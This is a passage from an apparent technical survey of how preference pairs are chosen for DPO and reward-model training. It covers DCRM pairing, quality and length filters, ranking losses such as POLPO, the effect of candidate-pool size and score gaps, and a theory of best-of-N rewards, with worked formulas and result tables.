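Two responses can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality. If the chosen response happens to be chattier than the rejected one, DPO makes the policy chattier too. *DCRM* therefore proposes a measure that is high when the score gap is large and the two responses are otherwise similar:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

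Here $e$ is the edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into the other. The second distance, $p$, is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference policy. The numerator is zero when the scores are equal and approaches 0.5 as the gap between them grows.

Best-of-$N^2$ pairing computes this measure for every pair in the pool and keeps the pair with the highest value. Suppose that A and H have an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 59, and that A and G have 250 and 29. A over H then scores 0.493/460, or 0.0011, and A over G scores 0.448/280, or 0.0016. A over G therefore ranks higher, although its score gap is smaller, at 2.9. Similarity alone is not enough for a pair to be chosen. C and D have a score gap of 0.2, which gives a numerator of only 0.05, so their denominator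 would have to be about one-ninth of that for A and G for C over D to match A over G.

In this example, raising the gap from 2.9 to 5.0 increases the numerator by only 10%, because the logistic function flattens out. The *DCRM* experiments used a reward model with a much narrower scale, where the average gap was between 0.01 and 0.05. The logistic function is almost a straight line for gaps that small, so the measure was roughly proportional to the score gap divided by the distance. The reward model's scale therefore affects how strongly the rule favours large gaps.

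The experiments used five responses per prompt and 60,000 prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Model | Source of the responses | Before DPO | Max–min pairing | Best-of-$N^2$ pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Own | 12.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 12.6% | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Own | 14.2% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
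| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 14.2% | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The new rule gained about two points in three settings and nothing in the fourth. For LLaMA-3.2's own responses, it reduced the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and almost halved the log-probability difference, while the average score gap fell by only 15%. LLaMA-2's responses were probably so similar to one another that max–min pairing already chose nearly the best pairs available.

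Tests with parts of the formula removed show that the score gap matters most. When the rule ignored the gap and picked the pair with the smallest distance, LLaMA-2's win rate was only 14.8%. The evidence that the distances help is weaker, because removing the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the result on Arena-Hard, another set of test questions, from 16.1% to 14.6%.

*DCRM* also checks whether the rule reduces irrelevant differences. GPT-4o-mini named the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs. The share of differences that were real improvements in quality rose from 43% to 45% for LLaMA-3.2 and stayed at about 42% for LLaMA-2. If the method works by removing irrelevant differences, the effect on the data is small.

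### Quality floors, minimum gaps and length limits

Developers often combine a pairing rule with filters. The table shows the settings of two recipes. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese language models, and *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained to transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese.

| | LLM-jp-4, helpfulness | LLM-jp-4, safety | DharmaOCR |
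|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per prompt | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge's scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 1,000 |
| Lowest score allowed for the chosen response | 7 | 4 | 800 |
| Smallest score gap allowed | 2 | 1 | 200 if the chosen response scores 900 or more, otherwise 400 |
| Largest length ratio allowed | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Pairing rule | Max–min | Max–min | All pairs that pass |

For LLM-jp-4, the developers sampled four responses per prompt from the model at a temperature of 1.0. They told the judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning that precedes an answer. After they applied max–min pairing and the filters, 154,561 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

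The minimum score excludes prompts on which every response is bad. Without it, max–min pairing would mark the least bad response as chosen, and DPO would make it more likely relative to an even worse one. A fixed minimum makes sense for a judge's ratings, which are meant to be absolute, but not for the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons. The filter also removes the prompts that are hardest for the model, where it has the most to learn but cannot yet produce a good response.

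The minimum gap reduces the risk of mislabelled pairs. A judge that gives a response 7 out of 10 might well give it 8 another time, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that one response is better. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues accept a one-point gap for safety, where the scale has only five steps.

Many judges prefer long answers. If the chosen responses are usually much longer than the rejected ones, the policy can learn to write longer answers rather than better ones. The LLM-jp-4 recipe therefore drops a pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. An answer of 300 tokens could be paired with one of 200 but not with one of 190. This length limit removes only the most extreme cases. If every chosen response were 1.4 times as long as the rejected one, all the pairs would pass and the bias would remain.

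Ties are common when a judge gives whole-number scores. If several responses share the top score, the LLM-jp-4 recipe chooses one of them at random. If several share the lowest score, it rejects up to two of them, also at random. So scores of 8, 8, 5 and 5 give two pairs with the same chosen response. Four equal scores give none, because the gap is zero. Scores of 9, 8, 8 and 8 also give none, although one response scores higher than the rest.

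DharmaOCR used five candidates per document, one from each of four models plus a reference transcription. A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored each candidate on completeness, accuracy, formatting and structure, and Cardoso and colleagues averaged the four scores. They formed all ten pairs for each of 23,726 documents. The filters, together with checks for outliers and bias, reduced the 237,260 pairs to 49,170, about two per document.

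Suppose the five candidates score 950, 880, 700, 450 and 300. The best one needs a gap of 200, so it forms pairs with the last three. The second-best scores below 900 and needs a gap of 400, so it forms pairs with the last two. The rule discards the other five pairs, three of them because both responses score below 800. Cardoso and colleagues require a larger gap for mediocre chosen responses because such a response is a useful example only next to a much worse one. With a small gap, the updates for the two responses can also become so similar that they interfere with each other.

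Transcription models sometimes get stuck repeating the same words until they reach the length limit, which wastes computing time and spoils the output. Cardoso and colleagues deliberately kept such responses on the rejected side. A plain threshold concentrates on bad outliers by accident, but that concentration was useful here because the aim was to eliminate one particular failure. DPO made repetition rarer in all five models they trained. On a 496-page test, the number of pages with repetition fell from eight to one for Nanonets-OCR2-3B and from 80 to 20 for gemma-3-4b. Transcription quality stayed about the same or improved slightly in four of the models, but in Qwen2.5-VL-3B it fell from 0.819 to 0.793 on a scale from 0 to 1.

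### Losses that use the whole ranking

Instead of picking pairs, a developer can train on the ranking itself. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from two responses to any number. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which someone picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $s_k$ is the reward of the response in position $k$, the probability of the whole ranking is

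$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_N \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{s_j}}.$$

To train a policy, the developer uses the policy's implicit rewards as the $s_k$ and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. With two responses, this is the DPO loss.

A complete ranking contains more information than one pair, but it also includes more doubtful comparisons. Even if the scores in the example were exactly right, the order from A to H would occur only 0.6% of the time under this model. It is still the most likely order, but the loss treats every comparison in it as correct, including C over D, which is close to a coin toss.

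The worst response still influences training when the loss uses the whole ranking. At the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, the loss pushes H's log-probability down about twice as strongly as it pushes A's up. A is a candidate only in the first choice, where it is chosen, while H is a candidate in all seven and is never chosen. The same would happen if H were only slightly worse than G, since this loss, like DPO's, does not depend on the size of the gaps between reward-model scores.

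Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, avoid doubtful comparisons by leaving some pairs unranked. Their method, POLPO, is for tasks with several automatic checks, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. One program ranks above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Suppose one program passes tests 1 and 2, a second passes only test 3, and a third passes only test 1. The first ranks above the third, but the second is not comparable with either.

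The loss sums the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons. Here there are three such rankings, one for each possible position of the second program. Their probabilities sum to the Bradley–Terry probability that the first program beats the third, so the second program has no effect on the loss. With a single known comparison, POLPO is therefore the same as DPO.

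POLPO and DPO on pairs give different probabilities when comparisons overlap. If one program ranks above two others and all implicit rewards are equal, POLPO gives that result a probability of 1/3, because each of the three programs is equally likely to come first. DPO on the two pairs gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because it treats the two comparisons as independent, although a program that ranks above one of the others is more likely to rank above the second.

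Yamashita and colleagues tested POLPO against DPO on all the known comparisons, sampling new responses from the policy throughout training. The table gives the share of problems on which a response passed every check. MBPP and APPS are programming tests, and the other two measure how well a model follows several instructions at once.

| Test | Model | DPO on all pairs | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Qwen3-0.6B | 39.7% | 44.7% |
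| MBPP | Qwen3-4B | 66.3% | 67.9% |
| APPS, introductory problems | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 21.7% | 25.9% |
| IFM5 | Qwen3-4B | 61.0% | 61.3% |
| MulDimIF | Qwen3-4B | 89.0% | 90.1% |

POLPO was clearly ahead on MBPP with the smaller model. It had a similar lead on APPS, but that result comes from a single training run. On IFM5, the two methods performed about the same. Leaving some pairs unranked may account for part of the gain, since a version of POLPO that ranked programs by the share of tests passed reached 42.0% on MBPP with the smaller model. The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from a group of responses if none of them ranks above another.

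A score threshold also leaves some pairs of responses unordered, so a developer could train on the seven pairs from the example with the same loss. The result would still depend on the reward model's ranking, which can put two responses in the wrong order, whereas a program's test results are facts about the program. POLPO's advantage over separate pairs may be smaller when some comparisons are false.

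## How the number of candidates and the score gap affect training

Under max–min pairing, a larger candidate pool improves the chosen response, worsens the rejected one and widens the score gap between them. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution. The best of five candidates then scores 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average and the worst 1.16 below it, a gap of 2.3 standard deviations. With 200 candidates, the expected gap is 5.5 standard deviations. Wider gaps make wrong labels rarer, but Xiao and colleagues found that the gains from sampling more responses soon run out.

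### Max–min pairing with up to 400 candidates

The experiments used four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 could already follow instructions. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 could only continue text, so Xiao and colleagues first fine-tuned them on example conversations. Each model answered the UltraFeedback prompts at a temperature of 0.8, and ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored the answers. Each model then trained with DPO for one pass over the data, with one pair per prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

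| Model | Before DPO | Max–min, 2 candidates | Max–min, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, fine-tuned | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

No model improved steadily as the number of candidates increased from five to 200. The fine-tuned Llama model's performance fluctuated, while Mistral-7B-Instruct's rose slightly and then declined. Xiao and colleagues also tried 400 candidates with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gaps in the next table are calculated by assuming a normal distribution rather than measured.

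| Candidates | Expected score gap | Win rate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1σ | 31.9% |
| 5 | 2.3σ | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7σ | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6σ | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.5σ | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.9σ | 42.0% |

Sampling 400 candidates takes 80 times as much compute as sampling five, and the resulting policy was three points worse. Many recipes sample only a few candidates. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses max–min pairing on the grounds that five samples per prompt already bring significant gains, and the developers of LLM-jp-4 sample four.

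### Seven reward positions

To find out which part of the ranking makes the best pairs, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses per prompt. They kept the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and the five with scores closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. They built a separate dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven responses and trained four models on each dataset, producing 84 policies.

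This method needs a large pool. The eight scores in the earlier example have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.45, so the responses closest to $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$ are A and H, the same pair that max–min pairing gives.

For most models, the best pairs had a chosen response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ and a rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about three points more than max–min pairing with five candidates. Pairs with small gaps did much worse. With the same chosen responses but rejected responses at $\mu + \sigma$, the same model reached only 34.63%. Still, none of the 21 datasets left a model worse than it was before DPO.

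A repeat with 400 candidates shows the pattern in more detail. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Rejected response | Highest score chosen | μ+2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ−2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ−σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ+σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ+2σ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that rejecting the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ is crucial, but their results support only the weaker claim that the rejected response should be neither the lowest-scoring one nor close to the chosen one. When the highest-scoring response was the chosen one, moving the rejected response from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to the mean lowered the win rate by less than a point. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate near 50% can have a standard error of almost two points, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

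Xiao and colleagues also tried rejecting the responses closest to $\mu - 3\sigma$ and $\mu - 4\sigma$. The win rates were 44.1% and 43.6%, compared with 43.1% for the lowest-scoring response and 48.1% for $\mu - 2\sigma$. But the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is on average only 2.75 standard deviations below the mean. The response closest to $\mu - 4\sigma$ is therefore nearly always the lowest-scoring one, and the response closest to $\mu - 3\sigma$ often is. In effect, they trained on almost the same data three times, and the win rates varied by one percentage point.

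A gain of five points is surprisingly large for a step from $-2.75\sigma$ to $-2\sigma$. One possible reason is that real scores have a longer lower tail than a normal distribution, so the worst of 200 responses is an outlier, such as an answer in the wrong language. Errors in the reward model's scores at the extremes may also contribute.

A developer may not need 200 candidates to get pairs like the best ones. With about 27 candidates, the expected highest and lowest scores are $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$. Max–min pairing with 20 candidates reached 46.9%, close to the 48.2% that Xiao and colleagues got by picking responses at these scores from 200 candidates.

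### Why extreme pairs train worse

Xiao and colleagues recorded the training loss for six datasets that all used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. When the rejected response was at $\mu + 2\sigma$, the loss hardly fell, which suggests that the policy could not find a consistent difference between the two responses. The loss fell furthest on the max–min pairs, but these produced a worse policy than pairs with a rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$. Increasing the pool from five to 400 candidates also lowered the training loss without improving the win rate.

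Xiao and colleagues call this overfitting, but the policy saw each pair only once, so it probably did not memorise individual pairs. More likely, it learned some feature that separates excellent responses from terrible ones across many prompts. Such a feature makes the loss small but does little to improve responses that are already decent.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. For large $N$, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Substituting this gap into the DPO loss makes both the loss and the learning signal almost zero. But the DPO loss uses the policy's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, so a wide score gap can weaken the signal only indirectly. If the policy quickly learns to tell two very different responses apart, their implicit rewards diverge and the pair's weight falls.

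*AIR* (2025) provides independent evidence for moderate score gaps. It used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to rate responses, then built datasets of similar size from pairs with different gaps. Models trained on pairs whose ratings differed by 2 or 3 scored an average of 1.29 points higher across several benchmarks than those trained on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than those trained on pairs with a gap of 4 or more.

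Such comparisons are hard to interpret when dataset sizes differ. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tests minimum gaps of one to five points in Direct Nash Optimization, a method that trains in rounds and can use responses from a stronger "teacher" model. Raising the minimum from one point to five also cut the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. The teacher's share of the chosen responses changed too, from about 30% at the two lowest settings to 35–38% at the others.

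### The best of N against the worst of five

Calculating $\mu - 2\sigma$ reliably takes many samples. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a simpler rule:

1. Sample five responses and take the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
2. Sample more responses, up to a total of $N$.
3. Take the highest-scoring of all $N$ as chosen.

With five candidates, this is max–min pairing. As the number of candidates $N$ grows, the chosen response gets better while the rejected one stays the same. All four models improved fairly steadily between five and 200 candidates, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. That model improved and then levelled off with a second reward model, Skywork. Tests of knowledge and mathematics showed no loss of ability.

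The lowest-scoring of five responses only loosely approximates $\mu - 2\sigma$, though Xiao and colleagues describe it as an effective proxy. If scores are normally distributed, its score averages $\mu - 1.16\sigma$, falling below $\mu - 2\sigma$ for only 11% of prompts and above the mean for 3%. Using it as the rejected response probably still works because the exact score matters little within a wide range. In the 400-candidate test, when the highest-scoring response was the chosen one, any rejected response between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and the mean gave nearly the same win rate, and the worst of five usually falls in that range.

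The benefit of the extra sampling also depends on the baseline. Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% for their method with 400 candidates, against 45.2% for their own max–min run with five. But the SimPO paper reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five candidates, and against that baseline, 80 times the sampling gains only 0.9 points. The 49.1% is also identical to the result for preferring the highest-scoring response over the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$, so it probably comes from that rule and not from using the worst of five as the rejected response.

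### The reward that best-of-N pairs teach

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (May 2026) study theoretically what a reward model learns from pairs in which the chosen response is the best of $N$. They assume that the responses have a true ranking without ties, and that the labeller always finds the best of $N$ responses drawn from a base distribution $P_{\text{base}}$. In practice, the rejected response is either a random other response from the same pool or the worst one. They start with the case where the rejected response is a separate draw from $P_{\text{base}}$, because the mathematics is simpler.

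Let $q(y)$ be the probability that a random response ranks no higher than $y$, so that $q = 0.9$ for a response at the 90th percentile. For $y$ to be the best of $N$, all $N$ draws must rank no higher than $y$, and at least one must be $y$ itself. This gives

$$P_{\text{BoN}}(y) = q(y)^N - \big(q(y) - P_{\text{base}}(y)\big)^N \approx N\, q(y)^{N-1} P_{\text{base}}(y).$$

The approximation holds when every response has a low probability, as is usually true for long texts. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses the same formula.

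Now take two responses, $y$ and $y'$. The dataset contains $y$ as chosen and $y'$ as rejected with probability $P_{\text{BoN}}(y)P_{\text{base}}(y')$, and the reverse with probability $P_{\text{BoN}}(y')P_{\text{base}}(y)$. Among pairs of these two responses, the share in which $y$ is the chosen one is therefore

$$\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y)P_{\text{base}}(y')}{P_{\text{BoN}}(y)P_{\text{base}}(y') + P_{\text{BoN}}(y')P_{\text{base}}(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y')}{P_{\text{base}}(y')}\right).$$

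This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $\log\big(P_{\text{BoN}}(y)/P_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$. With unlimited data, a reward model learns this reward up to a constant for each prompt. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives the general theory behind this step.

When each individual response is rare, the learned reward is $(N-1)\log q(y)$ plus a constant, where $q(y)$ is the response's percentile. This reward rises with $q$, so it ranks all responses correctly. But it depends only on the percentile, so the best response gets the same reward whether it is much better than the second or only slightly better.

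For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th, the difference in learned reward, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin, is $(N-1)\log(0.9/0.5)$:

| $N$ | Margin | Share of pairs in which the 90th-percentile response is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 8 | 4.11 | 98% |

With $N = 2$, the worse response is the chosen one in 36% of these pairs, even though the labeller never makes a mistake. This happens when the 50th-percentile response is the better of two draws and the 90th-percentile response is drawn separately as the rejected one.

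If both responses come from one pool, as in practice, the better response always wins, so the loss has no finite minimum. Pukdee and colleagues therefore limit the size of the rewards. Under this limit, the learned margins approach those of the simpler case as $N$ grows. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is random and exponentially when it is the worst one. When it is the worst one, the simpler case draws it from a separate pool of $N$ responses. The guarantee is weaker than it looks for large $N$, because the range of rewards the model should learn grows with $N$ while the limit stays fixed.

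### Margin and connectivity

A reward model trained on limited data makes errors, and it ranks two responses wrongly only if the error exceeds the margin between them. Margins grow roughly in proportion to $N$, so a larger $N$ makes the ranking easier to learn.

Margins also grow faster with $N$ when more of the base distribution lies between the two responses, a quantity Pukdee and colleagues call the between-mass. A developer can therefore widen particular margins by changing which responses the base model tends to produce. For example, if a reward model has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, it helps if the pool contains many mediocre responses that rank between the two. Between-mass is only a rough guide because the margin depends on the ratio of the percentiles. The 90th and 50th percentiles have 40% of responses between them, as do the 50th and 10th, but for $N = 8$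 the margin is 4.1 for the first pair and 11.3 for the second.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea with 512 pairs and $N = 4$, keeping or discarding responses according to their scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, more low-scoring responses improved accuracy and more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On UltraFeedback, spreading out the middle and upper part of the score range helped. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy instead rose when they removed responses from the middle. They point out that the model's answers already clustered around the score of a typical correct solution, so the middle of its range was well above the scores of the plausible wrong answers in the test.

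A large $N$ makes the comparisons in the data less varied. If the rejected response is drawn separately, both responses come from the bottom half of the ranking in 12.5% of pairs for $N = 2$, but in only 0.2% for $N = 8$. With a large $N$, the reward model therefore has little direct evidence about which of two poor responses is better.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity called connectivity, $\lambda$. For any two reward functions, the difference between their margins can be squared and averaged over the training comparisons, and again over the test comparisons. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the training average to the test average across all pairs of reward functions. When it is low, two reward functions can have almost the same margins on the training comparisons but different margins on the test comparisons.

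They describe connectivity as exponentially small in $N$, but their theorem for separately drawn rejected responses does not quite prove this, because its lower bound shrinks exponentially while its upper bound includes a term that does not depend on $N$. In the limit of large $N$, the chosen response is always the best one, and the data compare every other response with it. These comparisons link any two responses indirectly, so connectivity can level off above zero. The exponential loss is more plausible for best-against-worst pairs. If the number of possible responses is finite, nearly all of these pairs consist of the same two responses as $N$ grows, and the data contain almost nothing about the rest.

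### The accuracy bound and the choice of N

Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and connectivity in one bound. For test pairs with percentiles $q$ and $q'$ and any $k > 0$, the share that the reward model ranks correctly is, with high probability, at least

$$\Pr\!\left(\left|\log\frac{q}{q'}\right| \ge k + \frac{M}{N}\right) - \frac{D\, C_n}{N^2 k^2 \lambda}.$$

The first term is a lower bound on the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $Nk$, where $M$ accounts for the part of the margin that does not grow with $N$. The second is an upper bound on the share of pairs on which the model's error exceeds $Nk$, and contains a constant $D$ and a term $C_n$ that falls as the number of training pairs $n$ rises. A larger $N$ helps through the factor $N^2$ but hurts if it lowers $\lambda$.

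They therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce, to get more out of each pair. When labels are cheap, they recommend a small $N$ and using the saved computing time for more pairs.

The second half of this advice saves compute; it does not improve accuracy. The number of pairs affects only $C_n$, so the $N$ that maximises $N^2\lambda$ is the same for small and large datasets. With enough pairs, the whole error term disappears and $N$ hardly matters. The bound does not imply that more data alone will ever make a small $N$ more accurate than a large one.

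Pukdee and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 16 artificial items, a small neural network as the true reward and separately drawn rejected responses. With few pairs, larger values of $N$ gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, $N = 2$ did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to ten percentage points higher than that of $N = 8$.

This crossover did not appear in real data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and a Skywork reward model ranked them. Pukdee and colleagues then trained a new reward model on the resulting pairs and measured how often its preferences matched Skywork's. A larger $N$ helped when there were few pairs, but with many pairs smaller values did as well, though no better. Best-against-worst pairs did better than best-against-random pairs in small datasets and about the same in large ones.

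Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs did not cover all responses evenly. The set-ups also differ in other ways. The real pairs came from shared pools, so the better response was always the preferred one. The new reward model had only one trainable layer on top of a fixed language model, which may have let it generalise from a few kinds of comparison to the rest.

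In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. Whether the larger $N$ saves labelling depends on what counts as a label:

| | $N = 16$ | $N = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Two-way comparisons to find the best response | 30,720 | 8,192 |

If a person can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as may be possible with images, the larger $N$ needs only a quarter as many decisions. Finding the best of 16 in a tournament takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues put the number at about $\log_2 N$, but that is the number of rounds. For long texts that people compare two at a time, $N = 2$ therefore needed less generation and less labelling, so there was no reason to use a large $N$.

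### What the learned reward implies for DPO

Pukdee and colleagues study only reward learning. They neither state nor test the extension to DPO, which is derived here from their result.

DPO minimises the same loss with the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward model. Suppose the candidates come from the reference policy and the rejected response is a separate draw. At the minimum, the implicit reward equals $\log(P_{\text{BoN}}/P_{\text{base}})$ plus a constant, so

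$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y)^{(N-1)/\beta}.$$

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) finds the same exponent of $1/\beta$ in a related case, where the chosen responses come from the reference policy and the rejected ones from another distribution.

The result has the form of a best-of-$M$ distribution with $M = 1 + (N-1)/\beta$. If $\beta = 1$, DPO would train the policy to match best-of-$N$ sampling exactly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and five candidates, the target would be the best of 41. Xiao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for three of their four models, which gives a target of the best of 401 for five candidates and the best of 19,901 for 200. To keep the same target when going from five candidates to 200, a developer would have to make $\beta$ about 50 times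 as large.

Max–min pairs have a stronger effect on the policy. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate pool of $N$, the factor becomes $\big(q/(1-q)\big)^{(N-1)/\beta}$. This grows so fast near $q = 1$ that, for $\beta \le N - 1$, nearly all the probability would go to the best responses. With a shared pool, the loss has no finite minimum. Under these conditions $\beta$ does little to keep the policy near the reference policy, and in practice the policy is restrained because training ends early. The derivation therefore shows which way the pairs push the policy, but not where it ends up. It fits the decline that Xiao and colleagues saw with large pools, but they did not vary $\beta$ along with $N$, so their results cannot confirm it.

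Gui and colleagues avoid the missing minimum by giving the loss a fixed target. They train on the best and worst of $N$ responses with a squared loss, which is smallest when the log-probability difference between the two has grown by

$$(N-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

relative to the reference policy. For $N = 8$, this is 18.15, the average value under the best-of-8 distribution. A second term in the loss makes the policy imitate the best response, because the squared loss, like DPO's, can improve while both responses become less likely. In tests on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, DPO needed much larger changes in behaviour to reach similar win rates, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of responses.

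### Comparing the two sets of results

Xiao and colleagues and Pukdee and colleagues agree that the first few extra candidates are the most valuable and that data consisting only of extremes leaves out useful comparisons, but their experiments differ. Xiao and colleagues kept the number of pairs per prompt fixed, used up to 400 candidates and judged the trained policies on a separate benchmark. Pukdee and colleagues varied the number of pairs, used up to 16 candidates on real data and judged reward models by their agreement with the model that supplied the labels.

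The two sets of results do not conflict. The decline that Xiao and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B-Instruct began somewhere between 20 and 60 candidates, beyond the range that Pukdee and colleagues tested on real data. The theory also assumes that the labels are always correct, so it cannot account for harm from a faulty reward model.

When a reward model provides the labels, five to 20 candidates per prompt are enough for max–min pairing, and any further budget is probably better spent on new prompts. If new prompts are not available and the developer samples more responses anyway, the rejected response should come from a small random subset of the pool rather than from the lowest-scoring responses overall.

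## Whether the chosen response or the contrast matters more

A developer can widen the score gap in a pair by finding a better chosen response or a worse rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* attributes most of what DPO achieves to the quality of the chosen response. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a reliable difference in quality between the two responses is enough to improve the model being trained, even if it could already write something better than either. Which view is right affects how much compute a developer needs, because good chosen responses usually take a large model or a large candidate pool, while a difference in quality is easy to produce.

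### The case for the chosen response

Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The DPO loss is then lowest for the policy

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The best-of-$N$ result in the previous section is the special case where $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy. Then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the policy reproduces the chosen responses' distribution. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. The rejected distribution often matters less, because the ratio is close to zero anyway wherever chosen responses are very rare.

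The argument is stronger when the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the policy as it trains. With a small $\beta$, every pair has a weight of about one half. The rejected responses then contribute almost nothing on average, because the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a policy's own samples, is zero. The training is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

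The main experiments started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. A Skywork reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst. One series of runs always rejected the worst response and varied the chosen one, and another always chose the best and varied the rejected one. The model's win rate before DPO was 12.7%.

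| Quality of the varied response | Chosen response varies | Rejected response varies |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | – |

Improving the chosen response gained 10.7 points, and worsening the rejected one gained 2.9. But a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so these runs do not separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the gap. Further runs separated them. Raising the average score of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98, while holding the average gap at about 3.5, increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 with the chosen responses fixed gained only 1.4 points. Accuracy on mathematics problems changed much less than the win rate in these runs.

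### Learning from two weak responses

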